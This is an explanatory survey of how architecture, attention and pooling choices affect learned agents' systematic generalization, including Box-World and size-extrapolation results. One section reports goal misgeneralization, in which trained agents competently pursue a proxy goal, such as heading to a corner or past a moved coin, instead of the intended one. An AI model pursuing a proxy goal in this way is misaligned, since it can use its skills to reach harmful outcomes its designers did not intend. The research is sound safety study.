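# Architectural Inductive Biases and Systematic Generalization in Learned Agents

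## What is systematic generalization in an agent, and what could its architecture contribute?

A learned agent is a computer program that acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated room or a road network, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Training covers only some of the situations the agent may later meet. Systematic generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts because the agent has learned the parts and how to combine them. Most learned agents contain a neural network, a large mathematical function with numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Before training, the designer chooses the network's architecture, which is the layout of its layers and connections. Since the 1980s, researchers have disputed how much systematic generalization a network can learn from examples and how much the designer has to supply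 through the architecture.

### A room with two keys

In an example task, a room of 5 × 5 squares, seen from above, holds an agent, a locked box and two keys. The box is red, blue or green. One key is the same colour as the box, and the other, the spare, is a different colour. On each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and it picks up a key by stepping onto it. Opening the box with the matching key earns one point. The episode (one attempt at one room) ends with no points if the agent picks up the spare or uses up its 60 steps.

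The agent's policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps its observations to actions. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favor actions that brought more reward. The aim is to maximize the return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the reward on the next step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019, *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.9, a one-point reward for opening the box on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return, so shorter routes to the box give a higher return.

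Suppose that in training the box is always in the top right corner, and a green box never comes with a red spare key. There are 24 × 23 × 22 = 12,144 ways to place the agent and the two keys, and five permitted colour pairings, so there are 60,720 possible rooms. The training distribution consists of these rooms and their probabilities, and the agent is trained on 200 of the rooms.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this set-up. A context is whatever fixes one version of the environment for a whole episode, such as a seed for the level generator or a list of parameters. The experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, trains the agent only on the training contexts, and measures its expected return on the test contexts. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no data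 from the test contexts beforehand and no further training on them. A policy with memory may still adapt to a test context during an episode.

A zero-shot test can still be in-distribution. The 60,520 permitted rooms left out of training are new to the agent, but they come from the same range as the 200 training rooms. A room with the box in the bottom left corner is out-of-distribution because it falls outside that range.

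### Many policies fit the same training set

Even if the agent opens the box in all 200 training rooms, the training reward doesn't determine which of the four actions its policy picks for observations that never came up. If there are u such observations, 4ᵘ deterministic policies behave identically throughout training. That is 1,048,576 policies for u = 10, and in the key room u is in the tens of thousands.

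Something other than the reward therefore has to select one. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with fitting a line to scattered points. Least squares considers only straight lines, so it assumes that a straight line plus noise produced the points. The learner needs fewer examples if that assumption is right, but if it is wrong, the learner will still fit a straight line however much data it has.

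Architecture is one of several sources of such preferences. Battaglia and colleagues also list the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the order of training examples, and artificial variation added to the data. Reinforcement learning has others, such as reward clipping, which Hessel and colleagues discuss. This common technique limits every reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. If a red box were worth five points and a blue box one, clipping would make their rewards equal, and the agent would have no reason to prefer red.

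Chance also affects how well an agent generalizes. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained five copies of one agent in a 9 × 9 gridworld. By design, the copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, including the initial weights. The agents practised lifting ten objects and putting three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there. Training accuracy averaged 0.99, while test accuracy averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across the five copies. Agents with nearly the same training accuracy had thus learned noticeably different policies, so a comparison of two architectures with one seed each is weak evidence of which generalizes better.

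An inductive bias that helps an agent generalize to one kind of change can hurt with another, so Kirk and colleagues call the aim of improving generalization underspecified without further assumptions. Removing a bias sometimes helps too. Hessel and colleagues point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which dropped the Go-specific knowledge built into its predecessor, played Go better, and could also learn chess and shogi. A claim that an architecture generalizes better is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change the agent must handle.

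### John, Mary and the dispute over neural networks

The argument about built-in structure goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which argued against neural networks as a theory of the human mind. Their evidence was systematicity, their term for the way the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others of related structure. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The classical explanation is that the mind builds the thought from separate symbols for John, loving and Mary, and works out the meaning from the symbols and their positions, so swapping John and Mary requires no new learning.

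Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks could do the same without becoming symbol systems. A network might represent "John loves Mary" by activating three features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. This works for one sentence, but if the network also represents "Bill hates Sally", the active features are the same as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing ties each person to the right verb. One could add a feature for every complete role, such as being the one who loves Mary, but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences. Similarly, if the network of an agent in the key room registers only that red, green, a key and a box are present, the agent cannot tell a red key and a green box from a green key and a red box.

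Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network can imitate a symbol-processing computer, but objected that the symbols would then provide all of the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes the later debate. Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that training can make a network systematic but can just as well make it recognize "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John", so any systematicity it has is a lucky accident. David Chalmers replied in 1993 that the original argument would also count against the brain, which is a neural network too. Others, including Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Hadley, argued that symbol systems have the same problem, since a programmer can write one whose rules cover one sentence and not the other.

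That last reply matters most for learned agents because it means that neither kind of architecture guarantees systematic behaviour, which depends instead on the rules the system ends up with.

Hadley also made the demand more precise by distinguishing degrees of systematicity. A weakly systematic learner can handle a new sentence if all its words have appeared in the same positions in other sentences. A strongly systematic learner can handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never a subject in training. In the key room, a green box with a red spare tests weak systematicity, since green boxes and red spares each occurred in training, but never together. If green keys had occurred only as spares, opening a green box would require strong systematicity.

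### Building entities and relations into the network

Thirty years later Battaglia and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed a middle way in which the network still learns, but entities and relations are built into its structure. An entity is a unit that the network can relate to others, such as an object, a limb or an image location. A relation is a property that holds between entities, such as "same colour as". A rule is a function that maps entities and relations to other entities and relations, and the network has to learn it during training. In these terms, standard neural network layers already differ in the assumptions built into them.

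| Layer | Entities | Which of them interact | Built-in assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Single units | All with all | Very little |
| Convolutional | Pixels or grid squares | Neighbours | The same local rule holds everywhere in the image |
| Recurrent | Steps in time | Each step with the one before | The same rule holds at every moment |
| Graph network | Nodes, such as objects | Whichever pairs the input links | The order of the nodes makes no difference |

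The case for the last row starts with the number of ways to order a set of objects. A fully connected network receives its objects as a list, and what it learns about one ordering need not carry over to another. Five keys have 120 orderings, and n objects have n!. A relational architecture applies the same learned function to every object or every linked pair, then combines the results by a sum, a mean or another operation that ignores order, so all 120 orderings give the same answer. Sharing the function also means that each scene supplies more training examples. Battaglia and colleagues count twelve examples of how one ball acts on another in a scene of four balls connected to one another by springs. The function doesn't depend on the number of objects, so the same network can run on six balls or sixty. Such schemes are generally called message passing. In attention, which is closely related,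 each entity takes a weighted average of information from the others.

An agent's architecture can limit how many entities its policy can handle. Wright and Horowitz (2019), in *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied self-driving vehicles at a point where two roads merge. The earlier solution was a fully connected controller, whose input has a fixed length, so its designers had to choose a maximum number of vehicles. If there were fewer vehicles, the rest of the input was filled with zeros, and if there were more, the extra vehicles were left uncontrolled. The paper's attention policy accepts any number of vehicles.

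The counting argument shows only that the agent can accept an input, not that it will act well on it. The shared function still comes from training. In the key room it might compare colours, as it should, or it might compare the keys' distances from the corner, if that happened to work in the 200 training rooms. As in the reply to Fodor and McLaughlin, the architecture makes a systematic rule easier to express but does not ensure that training finds it. Battaglia and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no method that reliably extracts discrete entities from raw images, and that graphs do not readily express recursion or "repeat until" instructions. Hill and colleagues collect cases of strong generalization in networks without special relational structure, so built-in relations may not be necessary either.

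### Four kinds of test

Experimenters use "generalization" for at least four different things, and a bias that helps with one may do nothing for the next.

Size extrapolation is performance on instances with more objects, more steps or more space than any in training, such as a 9 × 9 room, or five spare keys when training never had more than one. Kirk and colleagues call this productivity, a term borrowed from linguistics.

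A green box with a red spare key tests whether the agent can handle new combinations. The agent has seen each part before but not this pairing, which is the situation Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Passing in one such room proves little, because an agent that always went to the nearer key would open about half of these boxes without comparing colours. Success can count as systematic only if the test covers many arrangements.

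In shifted or altered scenes, the environment looks or works differently but the task stays the same. For example, the keys might be a paler shade, or the floor might be slippery. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built more than 224 such alterations of Atari video games, most of them simplifications. In one, a chicken has to cross a road on which the cars stand still.

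A conflict test puts an agent in a situation where two rules or goals that agreed throughout training require different behaviour. In every training room, "take the matching key to the box" and "take the matching key to the top right corner" earned the same reward. Moving the box to the bottom left corner shows which of the two the agent follows.

Real experiments often mix these. Moving an agent from a 5 × 5 room to a 9 × 9 room tests whether it can handle a larger size, but it also separates "go to the top right corner" from "go to the fifth square of the fifth row", which led to the same place in the smaller room. An agent that learned the second rule will fail in the larger room, and more practice at navigating large rooms would not fix this.

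### Losing the skill or keeping it for another goal

Suppose two agents are tested in the room with the moved box. One bumps along a wall until its steps run out. The other fetches the matching key by the shortest route, carries it to the empty top right corner and waits there. Both score zero, but the first has lost its competence in the new environment, while the second still competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization. In the paper's best-known example, a video-game agent had been trained with a coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past it to the end.

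Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable for an agent seeking reward under some reward function than for an arbitrary fixed policy with no goal. The agent with the key in the corner meets this criterion, and the one at the wall presumably does not. "Goal" here describes behaviour, implying nothing about what the agent wants, and several goals may fit the same path.

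Langosco and colleagues set out two conditions for the problem to arise. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some substitute goal must coincide with the intended one in training but differ from it later. They argue that nearly every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. Architecture may therefore influence which goal an agent learns, as well as how much of its skill carries over to new situations, which is the role Battaglia and colleagues had in mind. Its influence on the goal is hard to predict. For example, an agent that receives only the positions of objects relative to itself, with no walls or coordinates, could still learn to head for the corner by following the rule "after taking the key, keep going up and right."

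The two failures also differ in how dangerous they are. Langosco and colleagues note that an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The two failures can't be distinguished by score, so a conflict test has to record where the agent went.

### How much of the score survives

Raw scores from different games have different scales, and a convenient common measure is retained performance, the share of its original score that an agent keeps in a changed environment:

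retained performance = (changed score − minimum) / (original score − minimum)

The minimum is the score of a policy with no skill, usually one that acts at random. Suppose a random policy opens the box in 20 of 100 rooms, and a trained agent opens it in 80 of the original rooms and 50 of the changed ones. The agent retains (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, or half of what it had learned to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) divides the changed score by the original score without subtracting the minimum. That ratio would be 0.63 here, and an agent that fell to random play would still get 0.25. Blüml and colleagues subtract random scores measured in both the original and the altered game, which is sensible because an alteration can make the game easier for a random policy too.

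Even with the right minimum, a weak agent can have a high retention percentage. Suppose an agent opens 22 boxes in the original rooms and, by luck, 23 in the changed ones. With a minimum of 20, it retains 3/2, or 150%, though it can barely play. Another agent drops from 90 boxes to 70 and retains only 71%, but it is clearly the better agent. The closer the original score is to the minimum, the smaller the denominator and the more the ratio magnifies noise. Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them does not help, because, as Kirk and colleagues observe, a random policy is likely to show no gap.

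Real data show the same pattern. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of StarPilot, a shooting game from the ProcGen suite of automatically generated games, and tested them on new levels. On a scale that already subtracts a minimum, agents with 8 million steps of training scored 0.25 on the training levels and 0.26 on the new ones, which is 104% retained. Agents with 25 million steps scored 0.45 and 0.41, or 91%. The second group kept a smaller share and played far better on the new levels. (The two groups also differed in how many copies of the game ran in parallel, so the gain is not due to longer training for certain.)

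How an agent picks its actions at test time can matter more than any of this. In Miner, another ProcGen game, Keshari's trained networks averaged 5.93 on new levels when they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. A uniformly random player scored 1.17.

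## How do attention and message passing let one policy handle any number of objects?

Before an agent can keep any of its score in a room with more keys, its network has to accept the extra keys as input. A fully connected network can't do this, but Deep Sets, message passing and self-attention can, because each applies the same weights to every object. Assume from here on that the agent receives a list of N objects, each described by a vector of numbers such as its colour and coordinates. (Getting such a list out of an image is a separate problem.)

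### Separate weights for each place in the list

A fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, joins the object vectors into one long vector. Its first layer computes

h = σ(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W_N x_N + b),

where xᵢ is the ith object, Wᵢ is the block of weights that multiplies it, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The usual choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. There is no block W_{N+1}, so the network has nothing to multiply an extra object by.

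Zero padding, which the merging-traffic controller used, makes room for more objects but does not train the network to handle them. Suppose training has three objects and the test has six. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and for W₄, W₅ and W₆ that input is always zero. These blocks therefore still have roughly their initial random values when the test begins. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, trained a padded network to flip three switches with a simulated robot arm. It performed fairly well with fewer than three switches and failed completely with more.

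Separate blocks also have to learn the same rule independently, which takes more data. In the key room, an episode in which the matching key comes first in the list trains W₁, but not W₂, to recognize a matching key. When Zhou and colleagues trained policies to imitate 5,000 demonstrations of pushing three cubes into place, the fully connected network's success rate stayed near zero, while a self-attention policy's got close to 100%.

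If the environment always lists its objects in the same order, training doesn't teach a fully connected network to handle an object at a different place in the list. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) tested this by shuffling the object list of agents trained on 13 Atari games. The scene stayed the same, but the fully connected agents lost 85–93% of their score. In Breakout, one fell from 131 points to 2, while a transformer, a network built from self-attention layers, scored 323 before the shuffle and 313 after it.

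### Treating the objects as a set

A function is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs leaves the output unchanged:

f(x_π(1), …, x_π(N)) = f(x₁, …, x_N) for every reordering π.

A function is permutation equivariant if it produces one output per object and reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. A policy that picks one action for the whole scene should usually be permutation invariant, so that reordering the objects doesn't change the action. The layers inside it can be equivariant, so that each object keeps its own description until the policy picks an action.

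An agent can ignore the order of the objects without doing any worse if the reward and the workings of the environment don't depend on that order. Zhou and colleagues prove this with value iteration, which computes the best achievable return step by step. It starts with an estimate of zero for every situation and action, which is the same for any order. Each update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. Neither depends on the order, so the new estimate doesn't either, and nor do the optimal values to which the estimates converge.

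Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed a network that is invariant by construction:

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)), summing over all x in the set X.

A first network, φ, turns each object into a vector of features, and a second network, ρ, turns the sum of these vectors into the output. For an agent, Zhou and colleagues give φ the agent's own state along with each object and that object's goal. In the key room, φ could output the displacement from the agent to the key if the key matches the box, and zero if it doesn't. The sum would then point to the matching key no matter how many spare keys there were, and ρ would only have to turn it into a step.

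Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function has this form if the objects come from a countable collection, such as coloured keys on grid squares. The guarantee is weaker for objects with continuous features. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), the formula can then approximate any continuous invariant function on sets of one fixed size. Both results show that suitable φ and ρ exist, but not whether training finds them.

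Zaheer and colleagues also worked out what an equivariant layer must look like when each object is a single number. Each output is the object's own number times one weight, λ, plus the sum of all the numbers times another, γ. An ordinary layer from five objects to five outputs has 25 such weights, but this one has two for any number of objects.

Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up at most ten digits, then tested them on lists of up to 100. Deep Sets generalized much better than recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. When the digits were handwritten images, accuracy still fell as the lists got longer. The network misread about one image in 100, so the chance of at least one mistake among 50 images was 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, close to the observed failure rate. Even a correct rule can fail more often as objects are added, because small errors accumulate.

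### Messages between pairs of objects

Deep Sets processes each object without reference to the others until the sum, so ρ has to recover any interaction between objects from the total. Message passing computes interactions pair by pair. In the notation of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, each round updates the description h of every object u:

h_u⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σ MLP⁽ᵏ⁾(h_u⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, h_v⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, w_vu), summing over the neighbours v of u.

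Here w_vu describes the link from v to u, such as the distance between them, and MLP⁽ᵏ⁾ is a small fully connected network that all pairs share in round k. After K rounds, a readout combines the objects into one vector for the whole scene:

h_G = MLP⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾(Σ h_u⁽ᴷ⁾), summing over all objects u.

Two rounds of messages are enough for the key room. In the first, each key receives a message from the box containing its colour and updates its description to "matching" or "spare". In the second, the agent receives a message from every key, and the shared network can set the messages from spare keys to zero. The layer works for any number of keys, since a longer list only adds terms to the sum. If every object is linked to every other, though, the computation grows quickly, since ten objects exchange 90 messages per round and 100 exchange 9,900.

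### Self-attention

Self-attention also lets every object receive information from all the others, but the weight of each message depends on the contents of both. Stack the object vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Three learned matrices turn X into queries, Q = XW_Q, keys, K = XW_K (no relation to the keys in the room), and values, V = XW_V. The layer's output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where d is the length of each query vector. For a single object i, the computation runs as follows.

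1. The score of object j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d. Without the division, scores would typically get larger as the vectors got longer.
2. Softmax turns the scores zᵢⱼ into weights aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ), which are positive and add up to one.
3. The output for object i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

The agent's query might, for example, give a high score to any key of the box's colour. The sizes of W_Q, W_K and W_V depend on the length of an object's vector but not on N. The layer is also equivariant. Reordering the objects multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, so the scores become P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ and the values PV. Since PᵀP is the identity, the new output is P times the old one. Designers of language models deliberately break this symmetry by adding information about word order. Zhou and colleagues and Derstroff and colleagues leave this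 information out of their agents.

An agent needs a single action, so a final pooling step combines the outputs for each object. Zhou and colleagues sum them, while Derstroff and colleagues take their mean. Either way, the whole policy is permutation invariant.

### Accepting more objects and acting well on them

Running on any number of objects, in any order, still doesn't guarantee good behaviour at a number the agent never trained on.

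*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports a clear failure of this kind. A three-layer message-passing network could process graphs of 50 to 500 nodes, but its error rose significantly with size. Agents have done better over smaller ranges. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on three cubes or three switches and tested them on one to six. In most of the tests, Deep Sets and self-attention policies did about as well as or better than a hand-designed controller that handled one object at a time.

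The self-attention policies did poorly with a single cube or switch, which ought to be the easiest case. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the policies had come to rely on interactions between objects. Softmax gives a lone object a weight of exactly 1 whatever its score, which never happened in training with three objects.

An agent can also perform equally badly with any number of objects. In Tag, a game by Derstroff and colleagues, the player chases a target among distractors. Two transformers were trained with five distractors and tested with 0, 1, 5 and 10. One averaged about 22 catches per 500 steps at each count. The other, which differed only in receiving absolute rather than relative positions, never averaged more than 2.4.

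### Sum, mean or maximum

Pooling is one place where behaviour can change with the number of objects. Suppose φ should output 1 for the matching key and 0 for each spare, but after imperfect training it outputs 0.01 for each spare.

| Keys in the room | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 0.011 | 1 |

With 1,000 keys, spares contribute about 91% of the sum. The mean contains the same mixture and also shrinks, so the matching key contributes almost nothing to it. In both cases ρ receives inputs unlike any in training. Xu and colleagues show that ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the range of their training data, so ρ will be wrong there unless the correct answer is also linear.

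Adding spares can also affect the maximum, but the table doesn't show this because all its spares have the same small error. If the errors instead vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest averages 0.46 for ten spares, 0.75 for 100 and 0.97 for 1,000. With 1,000 spares, the highest value is about as likely to come from a spare as from the matching key.

The best choice depends on what the agent has to compute. In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) start by defining which inputs of different sizes should count as equivalent. A sum is consistent across sizes when adding an object made of zeros should change nothing, as in counting keys, provided φ maps zeros to zero. A mean is consistent when duplicating every object should change nothing, as in estimating the proportion of red keys. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*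 (2026) makes the same distinction between quantities that grow with the set and quantities normalized by its size. Levin and colleagues also require the function to be continuous, so that nearly equivalent inputs of different sizes get nearly the same output.

Finding the largest number of links at any node of a graph takes a sum over each node's neighbours, to count its links, and then a maximum over all nodes. In *Learning to Pool in Graph Neural Networks for Extrapolation* (2021), networks that pooled this way were almost perfect on larger graphs. This fits Xu and colleagues' argument that if the pooling supplies the non-linear step, the learned parts only need to compute linear functions, which they can extrapolate.

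This doesn't work for every task. *OOD Link Prediction Generalization Capabilities of Message-Passing GNNs in Larger Test Graphs* (2022) compared the three on predicting missing links, and all did poorly as the test graphs grew. For their Atari agents, Derstroff and colleagues rejected the sum because it scales badly with the number of objects, and chose the mean after early experiments.

### How attention gets diluted

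Attention is a weighted mean, so it can avoid the plain mean's problem by giving most of the weight to one object. But this gets harder as objects are added. Suppose one relevant object has an attention score 5 above every distractor. Its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + N − 1),

where e⁵ is about 148. That is about 0.94 for 10 objects, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000. The relevant object hasn't changed and still has the highest score by far, but with 1,000 objects 87% of the output comes from distractors. To keep a weight of 0.94 there, it would need a lead of about 9.7 instead of 5. In general, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of N.

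Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that training cannot prevent this for ordinary softmax attention with bounded scores. If all scores lie between m and M, no weight can exceed exp(M − m)/N, which goes to zero as N grows. Scores are bounded in a standard transformer whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. In two Gemma language models, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 and 5.8, so a lead of 5 over every distractor is realistic, though slightly generous.

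Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention layer to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. They call this a sharp task, meaning that the answer depends on a fixed number of the inputs. Choosing the matching key is also a sharp task. Dilution of attention does no harm when the agent needs an average over everything, such as the mean speed of the surrounding traffic.

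Dilution hardly matters for agents with few objects. The largest Tag scenes with ten distractors contain 14 objects, and a lead of 5 still gives a weight of 0.92. Dilution is far more visible in language models. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained one to pick the document that answers a question from a collection of 256, then gave it larger collections. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and the model's accuracy on one dataset fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. Dilution wasn't the only cause, since the right document also had the highest score less often.

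### Remedies for dilution

The lead has to grow with the logarithm of N, so one remedy is to multiply all scores by s·log N, where s is a constant. If the relevant object's original lead is Δ, its weight becomes roughly 1/(1 + N^(1−sΔ)), which does not fall towards zero if sΔ is above 1. In the example above, if s is set to give a lead of 5 at 10 objects, the lead becomes 10 at 100 objects and 15 at 1,000, so the weight rises from 0.94 to above 0.99.

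Log scaling works less well with real distractors. With 10,000 documents, it raised the accuracy of Gollapudi and colleagues' model from 0.2% to about 17%, compared with 20.2% for a conventional search model. Keeping only the 256 documents with the highest scores halfway through the network worked slightly better, giving 18.8%. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so that a layer with no clear match outputs less, gave only 2.5%.

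Sharpening attention also magnifies the lead of a distractor that wrongly scores highest, so Veličković and colleagues sharpened the weights only when they were too spread out. This adaptive temperature raised accuracy on their maximum task from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. They call the method ad hoc, and their theorem still applies to it.

Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant objects a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used α-entmax, which gives object i the weight

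[(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α−1)).

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to one. With α = 1.5, a score of 5 for the relevant object and a score of 0 for each distractor, τ is 1.5. The relevant object then gets a weight of (2.5 − 1.5)² = 1, and every distractor gets 0, however many there are.

Vasylenko and colleagues combined α-entmax with a learned rescaling of the attention scores and trained small transformers to look up items in sequences of 64 tokens. On sequences 1,024 times as long, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 3.0% for softmax, 26.7% for log scaling, and 9.3% for α-entmax without the rescaling. But log scaling was better at copying long sequences, and every method failed completely at sorting lists eight times the training length, so dilution can't be the only obstacle to size extrapolation.

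Two projects have tried more selective attention in agents. One, *Pairwise is Not Enough* (2026), studies many agents finding routes through the same crowded map. It compares an ordinary graph network with a hypergraph network, in which one link can join a whole group of agents. It measures how concentrated the attention is using normalized entropy, which is 0 if all the attention goes to one neighbour and 1 if it is spread evenly. The hypergraph network had significantly lower entropy on every map, though concentrated attention can still be on the wrong neighbour.

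*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) trains a mask that removes parts of the observation from the attention calculation. In example scenes from an unseen Dodgeball level, the ordinary attention policy attended to several enemies, while the masked policy attended only to the agent's immediate surroundings. This should help if only nearby enemies matter, but it would hurt in a task where the relevant object is across the room.

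## Do relational agents solve larger problems than those they were trained on?

In some experiments, relational agents do solve larger problems than those they were trained on. In the best-known, from 2018, agents with self-attention solved puzzles more than twice as long as any in training, while agents without it failed almost all of them. But the relational agents had also done better on the training puzzles, so it is hard to tell how much of their lead came from generalization. The same is true of several later experiments. In the few comparisons where both agents did equally well in training, the relational agent's advantage on larger problems is smaller and less consistent.

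### Box-World

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo et al., 2018) introduced Box-World, which is similar to the key room but harder. Each level is a 12 × 12 pixel room with keys and boxes placed at random. A loose key is a single coloured pixel. A box is two adjacent pixels. The right one is the lock, whose colour shows which key opens it, and the left one is the content, usually another key. One box holds a white gem. To reach it, the agent might use a loose red key to get a blue key, then use the blue key to get the gem.

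The agent has to do more than match colours, because each key works only once and some boxes lie on distractor branches. A blue key may fit two locks, one on the way to the gem and one that leads to a dead end, so the agent has to look ahead along both branches before choosing. It gets 10 points for the gem and 1 for each correct box. If it opens a distractor box, it loses 1 point and the level ends.

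Training levels had one to four boxes on the path to the gem and up to four distractor branches. The branches were one box long in one variant and three in the other. An agent moving at random solves 2.3% of the one-box levels, so even an untrained agent occasionally finds the gem and can learn from it.

The relational agent starts with two small convolutional layers, which turn the image into a grid of feature vectors. It adds coordinates to each vector and treats every grid location, including empty floor, as an entity. One or more self-attention blocks then relate the locations to one another. The agent summarizes the room by taking the maximum of each feature over all locations, and a small fully connected network uses this summary to pick the move. The control agent is the same, except that it uses three to six blocks of ordinary convolutional layers instead of self-attention.

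The relational agent solved over 98% of levels in both variants. It needed only one attention block when distractor branches were short, but more when they were long. This is consistent with extra blocks helping the agent follow a chain of keys further. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both agents on new kinds of levels without further training.

| Levels | Relational agent | Convolutional control |
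|---|---|---|
| As in training (1–4 boxes) | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New key-lock pair on the path to the gem | 97% | 13% |

The key-lock pairs in the last row had appeared in training, but only on distractor branches, where using them lost the level. In the test, the agent had to use them to reach the gem. This is close to what Hadley called strong systematicity, because a familiar part has to play a new role.

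The attention weights suggest how the agent did it. In one attention head (one of several attention calculations running side by side), each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. The agent could have been matching colours, so Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead. Keys still attended to the locks they opened, so the network can learn which key fits which lock without any visual resemblance.

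### The control was already behind

The control failed at least a quarter of the training levels, and even an agent that follows the right rule accumulates mistakes on longer levels. If an agent opens the correct box with probability p every time, and the four training lengths are equally common, it solves (p + p² + p³ + p⁴)/4 of the training levels and pⁿ of the levels with n boxes.

For the relational agent, a training score of 98% gives p ≈ 0.992 per box, which predicts 92% at ten boxes, about what it achieved. For the control, 75% gives p ≈ 0.89, which predicts 49% at six boxes, 39% at eight and 30% at ten. It scored 5%, 0% and 0%. Accumulated mistakes alone would explain the 5% only if the control had solved about a third of its training levels.

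This looks like strong evidence that the control generalized worse, but it assumes that p is the same at every length. An agent that solved all the one-box and two-box levels, 80% of the three-box levels and 20% of the four-box levels would also average 75%. Its success rate would already be falling within the training range, so its failure at six boxes would reflect a difficulty with long puzzles in general.

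The relational agent may have outperformed the control because attention connects any two squares in one step, so a key at one end of the room could easily affect a lock at the other. Each of the control's convolutional layers passes information only between neighbouring squares, and its blocks contained 6 to 12 such layers in a room 12 squares wide. A fairer control would have had equally short connections, or enough extra training to reach 98% as well.

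Two later projects used Box-World but did not repeat the length test. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) reduced the room to 10 × 10 and the path to two boxes, because the original agents had needed between 200 million and 1.4 billion training steps. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) used a 7 × 7 room, also with two boxes on the path.

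Brothers found that the result depends heavily on how the agent summarizes the room. Taking the maximum worked best of four methods when the network received only the keys, locks and boxes (at most eight entities), but worst when it received every square (50 entities). The gem is white, the highest possible value in every colour channel, so a maximum picks it out easily. But the floor is light grey, and with dozens of floor squares in the input, the gem probably no longer stood out.

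### StarCraft II

Zambaldi and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent on seven mini-games from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a player commands many units. Here the control agent was much stronger.

| Mini-game | Relational agent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Move to Beacon | 27 | 27 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 |
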